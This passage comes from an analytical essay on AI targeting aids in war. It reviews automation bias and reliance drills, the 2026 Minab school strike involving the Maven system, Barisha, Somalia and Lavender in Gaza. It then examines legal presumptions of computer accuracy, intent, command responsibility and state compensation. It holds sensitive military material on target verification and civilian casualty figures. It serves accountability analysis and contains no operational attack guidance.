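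Hiding the machine's answer until the analyst has made a judgement looks more promising. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports results for 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence, 76 of which it got wrong. Seeing the model's top two answers made people considerably more accurate on the questions it got right. It did not meaningfully improve their accuracy on the questions it got wrong, where they adopted its wrong answers more than half the time. This pattern did not appear when people worked on parts of a question without seeing the model's answers. The tasks were not military, but the West Point cadets also answered before they saw any advice, which may be one reason they followed so little of the wrong advice.

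An analyst could describe the tubes at the shed before learning that the software had labelled them rockets. The analyst would still know from the shed's place in the queue that the software had flagged it, so the force would need to mix in some sheds that the software had not flagged. This takes time that counterfire rarely allows. The method also fails if the software has already discarded the alternative explanations. War on the Rocks (2026) calls this a "triage trap", in which the commander sees a single best target and never learns that there were competing explanations.

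Forces could also require analysts to give written reasons, though the evidence for this is indirect. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited in *What is Human in Judgment?*, found that the most effective designs make users engage critically with the output and verify it independently. It also found that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. Accepting "approved system, score 0.91" as a reason would achieve nothing. Asking analysts what they would expect to see if the tubes were irrigation pipe, and whether anyone had looked for it, would be more useful.

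*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes planting errors in an AI's output to see whether its users report them. In its hypothetical military case, commanders flag operators who miss obvious errors as possibly over-reliant, and may introduce a checklist if many operators have the same problem. Although this is only a proposal, such drills would tell analysts promptly and with certainty whether they were right, which real strikes seldom do. The drills might also keep analysts alert, if people are more vigilant with a system whose accuracy varies.

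A drill needs enough planted errors to give a useful estimate of how often a team catches them. If a team catches 24 out of 30, its true catch rate could be from about 63% to 90%. The organisers must also count how many correct recommendations the team rejects, because a team that expects planted errors may start rejecting everything. A planted error that everyone missed could end up on a real strike list, so the organisers need a reliable way to remove the false targets afterwards, or should run the drill only in exercises.

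## What strikes using AI targeting aids have shown

Mistakes are harder to identify after real strikes than in drills, where the organisers know which targets are false. Outsiders often do not know whether software helped to choose a target, and the attacking force may take months to work out what it hit. The best-documented mistake involving an AI targeting aid is the American strike on a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran.

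### Minab, 28 February 2026

At least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school on the first morning of the US-Israeli war on Iran. Staff had begun sending pupils home because of the war, but many parents had not yet arrived. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian harm, has named at least 157 people who died, including 123 children. A UN fact-finding mission reported the same totals, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

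Other death tolls differ, mostly because they are older. In March, the mission's chair cited more than 168 deaths (UN News, 2026). In April, the county prosecutor corrected an earlier figure of 168 to 156, including a six-month-old fetus. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults had died, a toll CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) repeated in July.

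President Trump suggested in March that Iran itself had hit the school. US officials told The New York Times that an investigation had found the United States responsible (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit.

*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Satellite images show that the school and the base shared a compound in 2013, but by 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. In December 2025, less than three months before the strike, people were apparently playing in the yard.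 The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

US databases still listed the compound as a military site. An analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a tool that was not connected to the database planners use to develop targets. Relying on press reports, 25 senators wrote that staff later reviewed the site several more times without updating that database (U.S. Senate, 2026). The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and that its replacement is years late. In a separate letter, Kaine (2026) asked Defense Secretary Hegseth what formal procedures analysts have for reporting doubts about a target.

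The analyst's note never reached the people who planned the strike, but other warnings apparently reached commanders. Xinhua's *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (2026) summarises what three sources told CNN. Both the old database and its replacement marked information on Iranian targets as needing an update before use, but senior commanders disregarded these warnings for "expediency". Pentagon leaders were pressing for targets, so staff first updated the records for those that seemed most dangerous, such as aircraft and missile launchers. Some records for less important targets were ten years old.

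It made sense to start with launchers, which can move and fire. But if the naval compound was too minor to re-check before the war, it was hardly urgent enough to attack on the first day, since it would still have been there a week later. Re-checking was also feasible. At half an hour each, 1,000 fixed sites would take 500 hours, or about nine analysts working eight hours a day for a week, and the senators write that the administration spent weeks planning the war. A recent image or a look at Google Maps would probably have raised concerns about this site. Jack Shanahan, who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

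#### What the software contributed

Most public information about Maven's role comes from a September Bloomberg investigation, whose sources were officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished review. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises it. Staff entered the site into the Maven Smart System with other candidates, and the system recommended it as a target for the first day. The software cut work on the target list from hours to minutes. Some Central Command personnel trusted it too much, and some expected it, for reasons that are unclear, to flag stale records or contradictory intelligence.

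Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data.

Palantir's denial and the officials' account could both be true. The record was wrong before Maven received it, so the software could have ranked the candidates as designed and still recommended a school. If commanders had presumed only that Maven worked as designed, they might have been right, but that presumption would have given them no reason to believe the compound was still military. Presuming that Maven's recommendations were correct would have meant accepting the mistaken record too.

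Even if the data was at fault, the software may have contributed to the error. If users believed that Maven had looked for stale records, they may have skipped a check that they would otherwise have made. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told Newsweek that in his experience civilian casualties often came from unchallenged assumptions, and that AI which copies existing military tasks "can speed up that type of error" (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

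But staff without AI could have made the same mistake from the same database, much as NATO planners misidentified the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Whether Maven made the strike more likely depends on how many targets a slower staff would have put on the first day's list, and whether the compound would have been among them. A shorter list might well have left the compound out, because the US Defense Intelligence Agency had historically paid more attention to Iran's missiles than to its navy (The New York Times, 2026).

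Accounts also differ on the role of Claude, the language model built into Maven. The New York Times reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but helps to identify points of interest, while The Decoder reported that it suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Retired General David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. Bloomberg also describes Maven as informing a decision that people made, but how much they examined is disputed.

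It is also unclear whether users saw or heeded the warnings. CNN's sources said that alerts were built into the platform for developing targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, while Bloomberg's sources described users who were waiting for Maven to raise such problems. Perhaps senior commanders saw the alerts and overrode them, while lower-level staff never saw them. Or so many Iranian records may have carried the same alert that people stopped treating it as a reason to doubt any particular target. In the first case, better displays would help the staff but not the commanders. In the second, somebody would have had to update the records or shorten the list.

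#### Who else could have stopped it

Few people had the job of looking for civilians near the targets. Bloomberg reported that the US military's teams for limiting civilian harm had shrunk by roughly 90% over several years, to fewer than 20 people, and that Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. No one on these teams reviewed the Minab site before the launch.

American doctrine also includes target vetting, an optional step in which staff check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it vetted them. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting for the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

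The UN mission concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military objective, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The Defense Department declined to comment on the mission's report. A senior administration official told Bloomberg that the United States does not target civilians.

#### Whether a presumption would have mattered

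If a presumption of accuracy had applied to Maven, the type of burden required to rebut it would have mattered. A warning that a record is old does not show that the site is probably a school, so under a burden of persuasion, commanders could have disregarded the warning and still followed the rule. Under a burden of production, they could have disputed whether a record's age is evidence against the recommendation.

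Limiting reliance to tested conditions would have given a clearer answer. A building's use can easily change in ten years, so nobody could have relied on the recommendation until someone had confirmed the record. The duty to verify every recommendation would have led to the same check and to a search of public sources.

According to CNN, however, the databases already required an update before use, and commanders went ahead without one. They might also have disregarded a stricter rule about reliance. Enforcing it would have required someone with the power to remove targets with outdated records from the list, even while the Pentagon was demanding more targets.

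### Barisha, October 2019

In the Syrian village of Barisha, Maven may have correctly detected everything it was used to find. US special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, and most American surveillance was pointed at it. About 300 metres away, a farm labourer named Barakat was travelling home from an olive press with two friends. *Maven's dawn*, a report for Airwars (Shabibi, 2026), states that Maven detected their vehicle after people had missed it. The ground commander then called in an attack. Barakat lost his right arm, and both of his friends died.

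The military rejected Barakat's claim that it had harmed civilians, so even the men's civilian status is officially in dispute. Barakat told the American broadcaster NPR that they had finished work, bought coffee and were on their way home. After NPR investigated, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results. Maven's part in the attack became public only in 2026, in Katrina Manson's book.

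Shabibi's account does not establish whether the software labelled the vehicle as hostile or only as a vehicle. If it labelled it only as a vehicle, the output was correct, but somebody then had to infer that a vehicle near the raid at night was a threat. A presumption of accuracy would not have supported that inference. If the software labelled the vehicle as an enemy one, the presumption would have supported the attack, and Barakat's friends would have depended on someone rebutting it before the helicopters arrived.

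The commander had little access to the evidence in the men's favour. A drone operator could not see that they had been pressing olives. The operator might have seen where the vehicle had come from and whether it was turning towards the soldiers, but only by moving a camera away from the compound. The men's lives may therefore have depended on whether a camera was free for long enough. Soldiers in the middle of a raid have a much better claim to urgency than planners who have weeks to prepare an attack on a building.

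The same detection could also have protected the men. Software that finds an overlooked vehicle gives a commander a reason to look again before firing, if procedures require treating a newly found vehicle as possibly civilian. Lewis told Newsweek that armed forces don't get features that prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them.

### Somalia after December 2017

US special forces began using Maven in Somalia in December 2017, at Baledogle airbase. In an analysis for Airwars, Shabibi found that civilian harm increased after Maven was introduced, and found no evidence that the software reduced it. The Intercept published a version titled *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*.

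A comparison like this is most useful for responding to the claim that AI made American strikes safer, which the people making it should support with evidence. It is much weaker as proof that Maven caused the additional deaths, because other things changed at about the same time. In March 2017, nine months before the software arrived, President Trump loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia. Looser rules can lead to more strikes and to strikes on less certain targets.

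Suppose a force carries out 15 strikes in the year before it adopts a targeting aid and 40 in the year after. Three strikes (one in five) kill civilians in the first year, and four (one in ten) do in the second. The number of strikes that kill civilians has risen by a third, although the risk per strike has halved. The software might have lowered the risk, or the force might have moved on to targets in open country. If the risk per strike had doubled instead, the new rules could explain the increase just as well as the software could.

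Other differences could distort the figures. Fighters may move into towns, commanders may use drones to support ground troops during a battle, and local reporters may get better at finding out who died. Mistakes also happened before the software was introduced, such as a US strike in September 2016 that killed up to 22 members of friendly forces.

The US military keeps secret which strikes used Maven. If researchers knew, they could compare those strikes with ones that did not use the software but took place in the same months, under the same rules and against similar targets. Instead, they have to treat every strike after December 2017 as though the software might have contributed, including those in which nobody looked at its output, and this makes any real effect, good or bad, harder to detect. If Maven affected only ten of the 40 strikes and doubled the risk in those, the average risk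 across all 40 would rise by a quarter, an increase that researchers could easily miss in such a small sample.

The early software may have been dangerous. More than half of its detections in Somalia were reportedly wrong at first, and Colin Carroll, who led its integration, told Manson that the country was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars. But the public record does not connect those detections to particular strikes, so it is unknown what a presumption of accuracy would have changed there.

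### Lavender in Gaza

The reports about Lavender come closest to describing a presumption of accuracy in practice. They describe routine use of a targeting aid, while the other cases mostly concern single events. The six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to +972 and Local Call said that, once the sample check put the list's accuracy at 90%, staff often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising an attack, mainly to check that the target was a man.

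At about 20 seconds per name, one person could review all 37,000 names on the list at its reported peak in about 206 hours, or 26 working days. If each name took an hour, 100 analysts would need about 46 days. That is a heavy demand in wartime, but not an absurd one for a decision about whether to kill somebody. A force that could not meet it could attack fewer people.

According to the investigation, the people wrongly named included relatives of fighters, people who shared a fighter's name and nickname, people using a phone that had once belonged to a fighter, and police officers and civil defence workers whose communications resembled those of fighters. Asking when a phone last changed hands might have exposed some of these mistakes.

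The sample check suggests that someone could have found much of the contrary evidence. To conclude that about one name in ten was wrong, the checkers must have had information that distinguished the wrong names from the right ones, presumably from the military's own files or other sources. Similar evidence probably existed for many other wrong names on the full list, but a reviewer could not have found it in 20 seconds. The check may also have missed some errors, which would put the real error rate above 10%.

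The Israeli military, which denies using AI to identify terrorist operatives, disputes this account and says that analysts must examine each target independently. Both accounts of how analysts review targets may be accurate, since the military described what its rules require and the officers described what they and their colleagues did. The officers' accounts are hard to test because they are anonymous, and the military has not released records of how long analysts spent on each target or how many names they rejected. It is also unclear from the length of the list how many of the people on it the military attacked.

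If the officers are right, staff already treated a name as correct unless it belonged to a woman, so formally adopting a presumption of accuracy would have changed little. Requiring them to verify each name would have changed a great deal. If the military is right, its analysts were already verifying each target, and a presumption would have removed that protection for people in Gaza.

### Averted mistakes and missing records

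Few cases are public in which a check stopped a mistaken attack, though such cases would help to settle how much checking achieves. One possible example involves Maven, to which Palantir added new features after the Minab strike. They re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for anything that would disqualify it, and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the features had already caught some anomalies. Nobody has published how many there were, or whether the military would otherwise have attacked the sites.

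The new features' usefulness depends on what they compare. If they check only the target database, they might flag a record as old, but they would still use the same wrong description of the Minab compound. Some targeting experts have suggested an automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps, which would not have relied on the mistaken record. The features may also make users less likely to look for stale records themselves. Some users trusted Maven to find them before it had any such function, and they now have more reason to do so.

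Torpey mentions another near miss, in which the US military nearly boarded a Chinese-flagged ship in the Middle East after a chatbot wrongly told a special operations analyst that it was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. A chatbot that answers an analyst's questions is not quite a targeting aid, but its answers can lead to the use of force in much the same way if nobody checks them. The episode supports human checks only if the boarding did not go ahead because somebody doubted the claim.

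Averted mistakes are hard to find because they leave no damage or deaths for outsiders to investigate. Successful strikes on real targets also get little scrutiny unless an armed force publicizes them. Airwars and journalists look where civilians have died, so they are much more likely to learn of a school destroyed by mistake than a farm shed. The known cases may therefore make mistakes look more typical of these systems than they are, and they leave out most small mistakes.

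Outsiders cannot calculate the net effect of these biases. O'Connor reports that the United States and Israel had struck 13,000 targets in Iran after a month. If the public knew of five mistaken strikes among them, the error rate would be about 0.04% if there were no others, and nearly 4% if only one mistake in a hundred had been found. Neither rate would measure how often the software was at fault. To work that out, outsiders would need to know which targets the software recommended, which recommendations people rejected, and what the force found after attacking the rest.

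The US military has been slow to collect some of this information even for itself. CNN reported in July that analysts had finished the first two stages of the standard damage assessment for Minab within a week. The third stage, in which analysts usually review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence, had not begun by early July. A US official told CNN that the separate investigation was meant to replace the third stage, but one of CNN's sources said the military could have done both at once.

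Investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April. The official said the later delay was due to the need to examine failures that went back years. Bloomberg reported in October that senior Pentagon officials planned to withhold the findings until after the 3 November midterm elections. The findings were still unpublished on 26 November.

An armed force can learn from a strike while keeping its findings from the public, but CNN's sources said that Central Command had also "locked down" what it learned from interviewing the people involved, letting only a handful of officers see it while other commanders were still attacking Iran. Those commanders could not use the lessons of Minab to decide which recommendations to doubt.

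They may have needed those lessons more as the war went on. In July, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, reportedly told officials in Washington that his forces had mostly exhausted the list of designated targets in Iran. That would have lowered the share of real targets among the remaining candidates, making new recommendations less reliable.

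## Proof and responsibility after a mistaken strike

If a strike like the one on Minab comes before a court or a claims body, someone will have to prove what the software did, what its users saw and what the commander believed. A presumption of accuracy could determine who has to prove these things and who loses if nobody can. English criminal courts already presume that computers work properly, a presumption that helped prosecutors convict hundreds of innocent people who ran post offices.

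### Horizon and the English presumption

A section of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who used computer evidence in a criminal trial to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, concluded that the section "serves no useful purpose", according to the Law Gazette, and Parliament repealed it with effect from 2000. That left a common-law rule under which courts presume that a computer worked properly until someone offers evidence that it did not, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes it.

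Post Office branches began using Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in 1999. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office demanded the amount from the sub-postmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch. It also prosecuted many sub-postmasters for theft or false accounting. By 2015, Horizon cases had led to more than 900 convictions, most in prosecutions the Post Office brought itself. The High Court found in 2019 that bugs in the software could create false shortfalls, and in 2024 Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute.

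In law, the accused only had to produce some evidence that Horizon might have failed, not prove that it had. But a sub-postmaster could see little beyond the shortfall on the screen, because Fujitsu and the Post Office held the error logs, the code and the reports from other branches. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, argued at her trial in 2010 that the computer might be at fault, and her lawyers repeatedly asked for more data. The jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021.

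The presumption was one of several causes of the wrongful convictions. The Post Office also failed to investigate the software properly and to disclose what it knew. Full disclosure would have given the accused the evidence they needed, but the presumption let prosecutors win without it. A burden of production therefore protects people only if they can obtain the evidence. The family beside the farm shed would be in a worse position than Misra, who had her own branch's records and a lawyer.

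Even a party that gets access may find only general faults. *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence* (2024) describes a software expert who documented 19,500 errors in the code of a breath-alcohol machine, the Alcotest 7110, and thought that nine could affect its readings. An American court ordered changes to the program but still admitted the disputed reading, partly because the expert could not say with reasonable certainty that an error had made it false. Relatives of a man killed by mistake could face the same difficulty, even with a list of the targeting aid's known errors, if they had to show which one had put him on the target list.

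Reform in England has been slow. The government's call for evidence closed in April 2025. In March 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to abolish the presumption (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). Under the amendment, a court could have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Lord Arbuthnot, who has long campaigned for the sub-postmasters, had the impression that the minister wanted to change the Criminal Procedure Rules instead. Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment, and the bill became law on 8 May as the Victims and Courts Act (UK Parliament, 2026).

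Court rules may not be able to abolish the presumption. The minutes of the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Meeting on Friday 12th June, 2026* (2026) record its view that the rules cannot determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because the common law governs that. If the same is true of computer evidence, new rules could make prosecutors hand over error logs earlier but would leave the presumption in place. The committee's next amendments, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, did not change the parts on expert evidence and hearsay.

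Baroness Kidron asked during the March debate how someone harmed by a glitch could make their case "without having proper access to the system" (Parallel Parliament). Disclosure rules could partly address this problem.

The government worries that making prosecutors prove that every device works would slow trials. Lord Arbuthnot replied with examples, taken from a letter the minister had sent him, of countries where criminal justice still functions under stricter rules. French courts require proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, German systems must pass formal tests before anyone can rely on their output, and India has a strict statutory procedure for authentication.

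One way to reduce the work of proving reliability is to treat simple devices differently from complex ones. Probable Futures, a British research project on AI in criminal justice, would put the burden on the prosecution and require closer scrutiny of complex or opaque systems. A proposed American rule of evidence (U.S. Courts, 2025) would hold machine output offered without an expert to the reliability test for expert testimony, but would exempt "simple scientific instruments". An advisory committee reviewed that proposal in May 2026 (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). On the same reasoning, an inquiry into a strike could accept a laser rangefinder's reading without much argument, but require the force to justify relying on a model that scores people as fighters.

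### What an official record proves

American judges have also disagreed about how far to trust a secret intelligence report. Adnan Latif, a Yemeni held at Guantánamo Bay, said he had travelled to Afghanistan for medical treatment. The government's case for detaining him rested mainly on a report of statements he had supposedly made after his capture in late 2001. Latif said the report was wrong. A district judge found it too unreliable to justify his detention and ordered his release in 2010.

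In *Latif v. Obama* (2011), the federal appeals court in Washington set that order aside by two votes to one. The majority applied the presumption of regularity, under which courts assume that officials have done their jobs properly unless clear evidence shows otherwise. The judge therefore had to presume that the report's writer had correctly identified the speaker and summarised the words, but did not have to presume that the speaker had told the truth.

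Judge David Tatel dissented. He pointed out that courts had normally applied this presumption to routine documents, such as tax records, that come from a familiar and open process. This report came from a secret wartime process that the judges knew very little about. Tatel also thought the majority had left detainees with little chance of contesting such reports.

The majority's distinction is useful for targeting. Suppose a log shows that the system scored the shed 0.91 at 14:06 and that an analyst approved it at 14:07. If the logging software is well tested and nobody has tampered with it, an investigator can reasonably presume that both events happened at those times, but the log is no evidence that the shed held rockets.

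But the distinction gave Latif little protection. The report was about his own words, so presuming that the writer had recorded them correctly established most of the government's case. A presumption of accuracy could have a similar effect on an inquiry. If a recommendation from an approved system is always a good enough reason to attack, a log showing that the system made the recommendation clears the commander without anyone having to ask about the footage.

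### Presuming a malfunction

Hiller and Sewell, two American scholars of business law, proposed the reverse presumption in 2025. Courts would presume that an AI system had malfunctioned if it was advanced, opaque and used for consequential decisions about individuals. The burden would fall on the developer or vendor, as the party best able to explain the decision, to rebut the presumption by showing how the system had reached it. Hiller and Sewell mainly have discrimination cases in mind, such as that of a job applicant who cannot find out why software turned them down.

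Many targeting aids would meet all three conditions. Before an attack, however, presuming a malfunction would be a poor rule. It would give no weight even to a well-tested detection, although the law lets commanders consider all available information. It would also give commanders a reason to ignore outputs that protect people, such as a warning that a building near the shed is a clinic.

The proposal makes more sense after an attack, because the armed force has the evidence and the victims do not. The International Court of Justice made some allowance for this kind of imbalance in the 1949 *Corfu Channel* case, which arose after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. It held that a state without access to another's territory could rely more freely on inference and circumstantial evidence. The court did not reverse the burden of proof, and its reasoning concerned control of territory,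 not of data, but the difficulty for the victim is similar.

A court could not presume that the machine malfunctioned in order to convict a commander, because the statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) gives the accused a right not to bear "any reversal of the burden of proof or any onus of rebuttal". The presumption could apply only to claims against the state, where the consequence is a payment or a finding of breach.

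In a claim against a state over a mistaken strike, it would be better to presume that its forces omitted a feasible precaution than that the software malfunctioned. At Minab, the software may have worked as designed on a mistaken record. The United States could then have fully rebutted a presumption of malfunction without explaining why it bombed a school. To rebut a presumption of omitted precautions, a state would have to show from its records what its staff had checked. A state that kept those records secret would lose the claim, but nobody would go to prison because records were missing.

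### What a prosecutor must prove

Criminal liability depends mostly on what the person who ordered the attack knew and intended. Under the ICC's statute, it is a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians who are not taking a direct part in hostilities. To prove this intent, the prosecutor must show that the accused was aware of the facts that made the victims civilians. A commander who believes a machine's false report that a lorry driver is a fighter lacks that awareness.

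Lawyers call this a mistake of fact. Coco explains that in the ICC system the mistake need not be reasonable. A commander who accepts the recommendation without opening the driver's file may be careless, but a commander who honestly believes it does not intend to attack a civilian. If the mistake was extremely unreasonable, judges may infer that the commander did not believe the recommendation. Mistaking one civilian for another is no excuse, because the commander still meant to attack a civilian.

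A commander on trial at the ICC for attacking civilians would have little need for a presumption of accuracy. The prosecution must already prove knowledge and intent, and automation bias makes that harder, because the more the commander trusted the machine, the less likely the commander was to suspect a mistake. Coco finds the same difficulty with the crime of launching an attack that causes clearly excessive civilian harm. The ICC's rules require the accused to have actually judged that the harm would be excessive, and an officer who relied on the software's low estimate would not have done so.

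One proposal would count wilful blindness as knowledge. It would cover a commander who realised that the driver was very probably a civilian and avoided asking so they could deny knowing. The ICC had not adopted this reading when Coco wrote. Coco adds that even if it did, the prosecutor might still fail to prove an intention to attack civilians.

Other courts have required less. Wilfully attacking civilians is a grave breach of *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, and the UN's Yugoslavia tribunal treated recklessness as a form of wilfulness. The Red Cross commentary defines a reckless person as someone who is not certain of a result but "accepts the possibility of it happening". This definition is workable only if the risk must also be unjustified in the circumstances, because some doubt about a target nearly always remains and almost every commander would otherwise count as reckless.

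Recklessness still requires awareness of the risk, so a commander who trusted the machine completely would escape this charge too. Negligence requires only that a person failed to notice an unjustifiable risk that a reasonable person would have noticed, though the American Model Penal Code adds that the failure must be a gross departure from reasonable care. Coco suggests that lawmakers consider a war crime based on negligence, or even strict liability, with lighter sentences than for intentional crimes.

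Four versions of the attack on the lorry driver show how much depends on the commander's state of mind. In each, the driver is a civilian, an approved system has recommended him as a target, and there is time to check.

| What happened before the attack | War crime requiring intent | Offence covering recklessness | Offence covering negligence | State's duty to take precautions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
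| Staff checked his phone history, deliveries and identity and found nothing wrong | No | No | No | Probably met |
| Nobody opened his file, which contained receipts for pipe deliveries | No | Probably not | Likely | Breached |
| The commander read a warning that his phone had changed hands, and attacked without a check | Probably not | Likely | Likely | Breached |
| The commander knew that he only delivered pipe | Yes | Yes | Yes | Breached |

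A presumption of accuracy would matter most in the second case. Under US military law, for example, an officer can be guilty of dereliction of duty through negligence. If commanders were under orders to presume that approved systems were right, a commander who failed to open the file would be hard to punish. The state would still have breached its duty to take precautions.

In the third case, the warning means that the commander can no longer claim ignorance of the risk. Approval of the system does not excuse ignoring specific information about this phone. A general label on old records is weaker evidence than a note about this phone, but ignoring the label can still be negligent if it required someone to confirm the record first.

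Repeated reliance on a system can make it harder to argue that civilian deaths were unintended. Suppose a commander knows that one recommendation in ten is wrong and approves 50 attacks without further checks. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 50 targets are fighters is about 0.5%. The ICC's statute treats people as intending a consequence if they know it "will occur in the ordinary course of events", and this commander knows that civilians will almost certainly die by mistake.

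A prosecutor could argue that this amounts to intent. The defence would answer that each attack was a separate act and that the commander honestly believed each target was probably a fighter. The defence would probably win on the charge of attacking civilians, because that crime requires intent to make civilians the object of the attack. The same figures would better support an argument that the method of attack was indiscriminate.

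### Superiors

Under command responsibility, a military commander can be guilty of crimes that subordinates commit. The ICC's version applies if the commander had effective control over the subordinates, knew or should have known about their crimes, and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish those crimes. "Should have known" is close to negligence, so the doctrine appears to cover a general who ignored reports that staff were approving names in 20 seconds.

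On the usual view of command responsibility, a commander is responsible only if subordinates committed a crime. If each analyst honestly believed the machine's output, none of them committed one, so the general cannot be held responsible on this basis. Coco describes a minority view that requires only a prohibited act, even if nobody who carried it out was culpable. Command responsibility could then cover even harm caused by an autonomous weapon, but Coco notes that courts have not accepted this view.

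The general's own orders are a more promising basis for a charge. A superior who has read the error reports and orders the attacks to continue knows of a risk that the analysts may not have noticed. Where recklessness is enough to convict, that superior could be guilty even if the analysts are innocent. According to CNN's sources, senior commanders disregarded warnings about old records before the war on Iran, so the exact content of those warnings would matter. The ICC could not easily try such a case because neither the United States nor Iran has joined the court.

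### Accidents and the state

A state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty. Under the general rules on state responsibility, it must make reparation for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches its international obligations. The acts of its armed forces, including acts that exceed their orders, are attributable to it. *Additional Protocol I of 1977* also makes a party that violates the treaty liable to pay compensation "if the case demands".

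In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, the law professor Rebecca Crootof (2026) argues that nobody should face criminal liability for a wartime act unless they acted wilfully, and that a state is not responsible unless it has committed an internationally wrongful act. Crootof considers both standards appropriate but thinks that together they leave a gap for accidents, and people accused of recklessness can answer that accidents happen in war.

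The gap is narrower for states than this suggests. Many of the accidents Crootof discusses were preventable, and failing to take a feasible precaution can itself be a wrongful act. In October 2015, for example, a US aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed at least 42 people. The American investigation concluded that some personnel had violated the law of armed conflict but had not committed a war crime, because they had not meant to attack a hospital. The military disciplined 16 people. Lawyers disagree about whether a state breaches the law when its forces take every feasible precaution and still kill civilians by mistake.

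Crootof's argument is stronger on what victims receive. A breach by the state does not give the driver's widow a court in which to sue, and even if another state brings a claim, she may get nothing from it. The United States paid $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed on Flight 655, but only in 1996, eight years after the *Vincennes* shot it down. The payment was part of a settlement that ended Iran's case before the International Court of Justice without a ruling on responsibility. After Kunduz, the United States gave families about $6,000 for each person killed, as condolence rather than legal compensation.

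Crootof therefore wants new mechanisms to compensate civilians harmed by accidents. If payment did not depend on fault, the widow would have to show only that the force had carried out the attack and that her husband was a civilian. She would not need to prove that the software had malfunctioned or that the commander had been careless, so a presumption of accuracy would be irrelevant to her claim.

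Compensation payments could also encourage better checking if they were large enough. For example, checking 1,000 targets at $1,000 each would cost $1 million. If the checks prevented 60 mistaken attacks, the force would save $360,000 in compensation at $6,000 per attack, or $3 million at $50,000 per attack. If payments were low, officials might come to see them as a cheaper substitute for checks that the law already requires, so compensation would have to come on top of the duty to take precautions.

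States have shown little interest in such a system, partly because they fear false claims and do not want to fund their enemies. Crootof admits that calling for accountability at present "feels like shouting into the wind".

### Whether blame would move to those who approved the system

A presumption of accuracy would shift attention from the commander's checks to the decision to approve the system. That could be fair, because an analyst with 20 seconds for each name cannot discover that the training data left out a type of clothing, while testers with six months might. Punishing the analyst for the testers' omission would not improve the next test.

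But the people who approve a system are hard to hold responsible. They act months or years before the strike, often as members of a committee, and their reviews are mostly secret. They have never heard of the driver and do not intend anyone to attack him. Complicity before the ICC normally requires that someone else commit a crime and that the accused act for the purpose of assisting it. Officials who approved a system carelessly would therefore almost never be guilty, and at most they might face discipline.

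The manufacturer is unlikely to pay either. Crootof writes that the US government protects military contractors from product liability, so taxpayers, soldiers and foreign civilians bear the consequences of defects. A manufacturer can also say, as Palantir did over Minab, that the customer is responsible for the data. The commander could then cite the approval, the approvers could cite the test results, and the developers could cite an outdated record that nobody had asked them to check.

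Which individual was at fault matters much less to the state's responsibility, because the commander, the analyst and the approving officials all act for the same state. If a feasible check was missing, the state is responsible whichever of them should have made it. The best way to keep individuals from escaping blame is to decide in advance who answers for what. Approving officials would answer for the tests and for the conditions of use they wrote down, the database's managers for its dates, and the commander for using the system outside those conditions or ignoring contrary evidence. More than one of them can be at fault for the same death.

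Removing blame from users might also make them less careful. Coco cites an experiment from 2000 in which people who had to answer for their decisions showed less automation bias, although later reviews have questioned how general that effect is. Coco also favours having operators write down their reasons for accepting a recommendation. These records would help an investigator too, if operators wrote them before they knew the result of the strike.

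### The records an investigator needs

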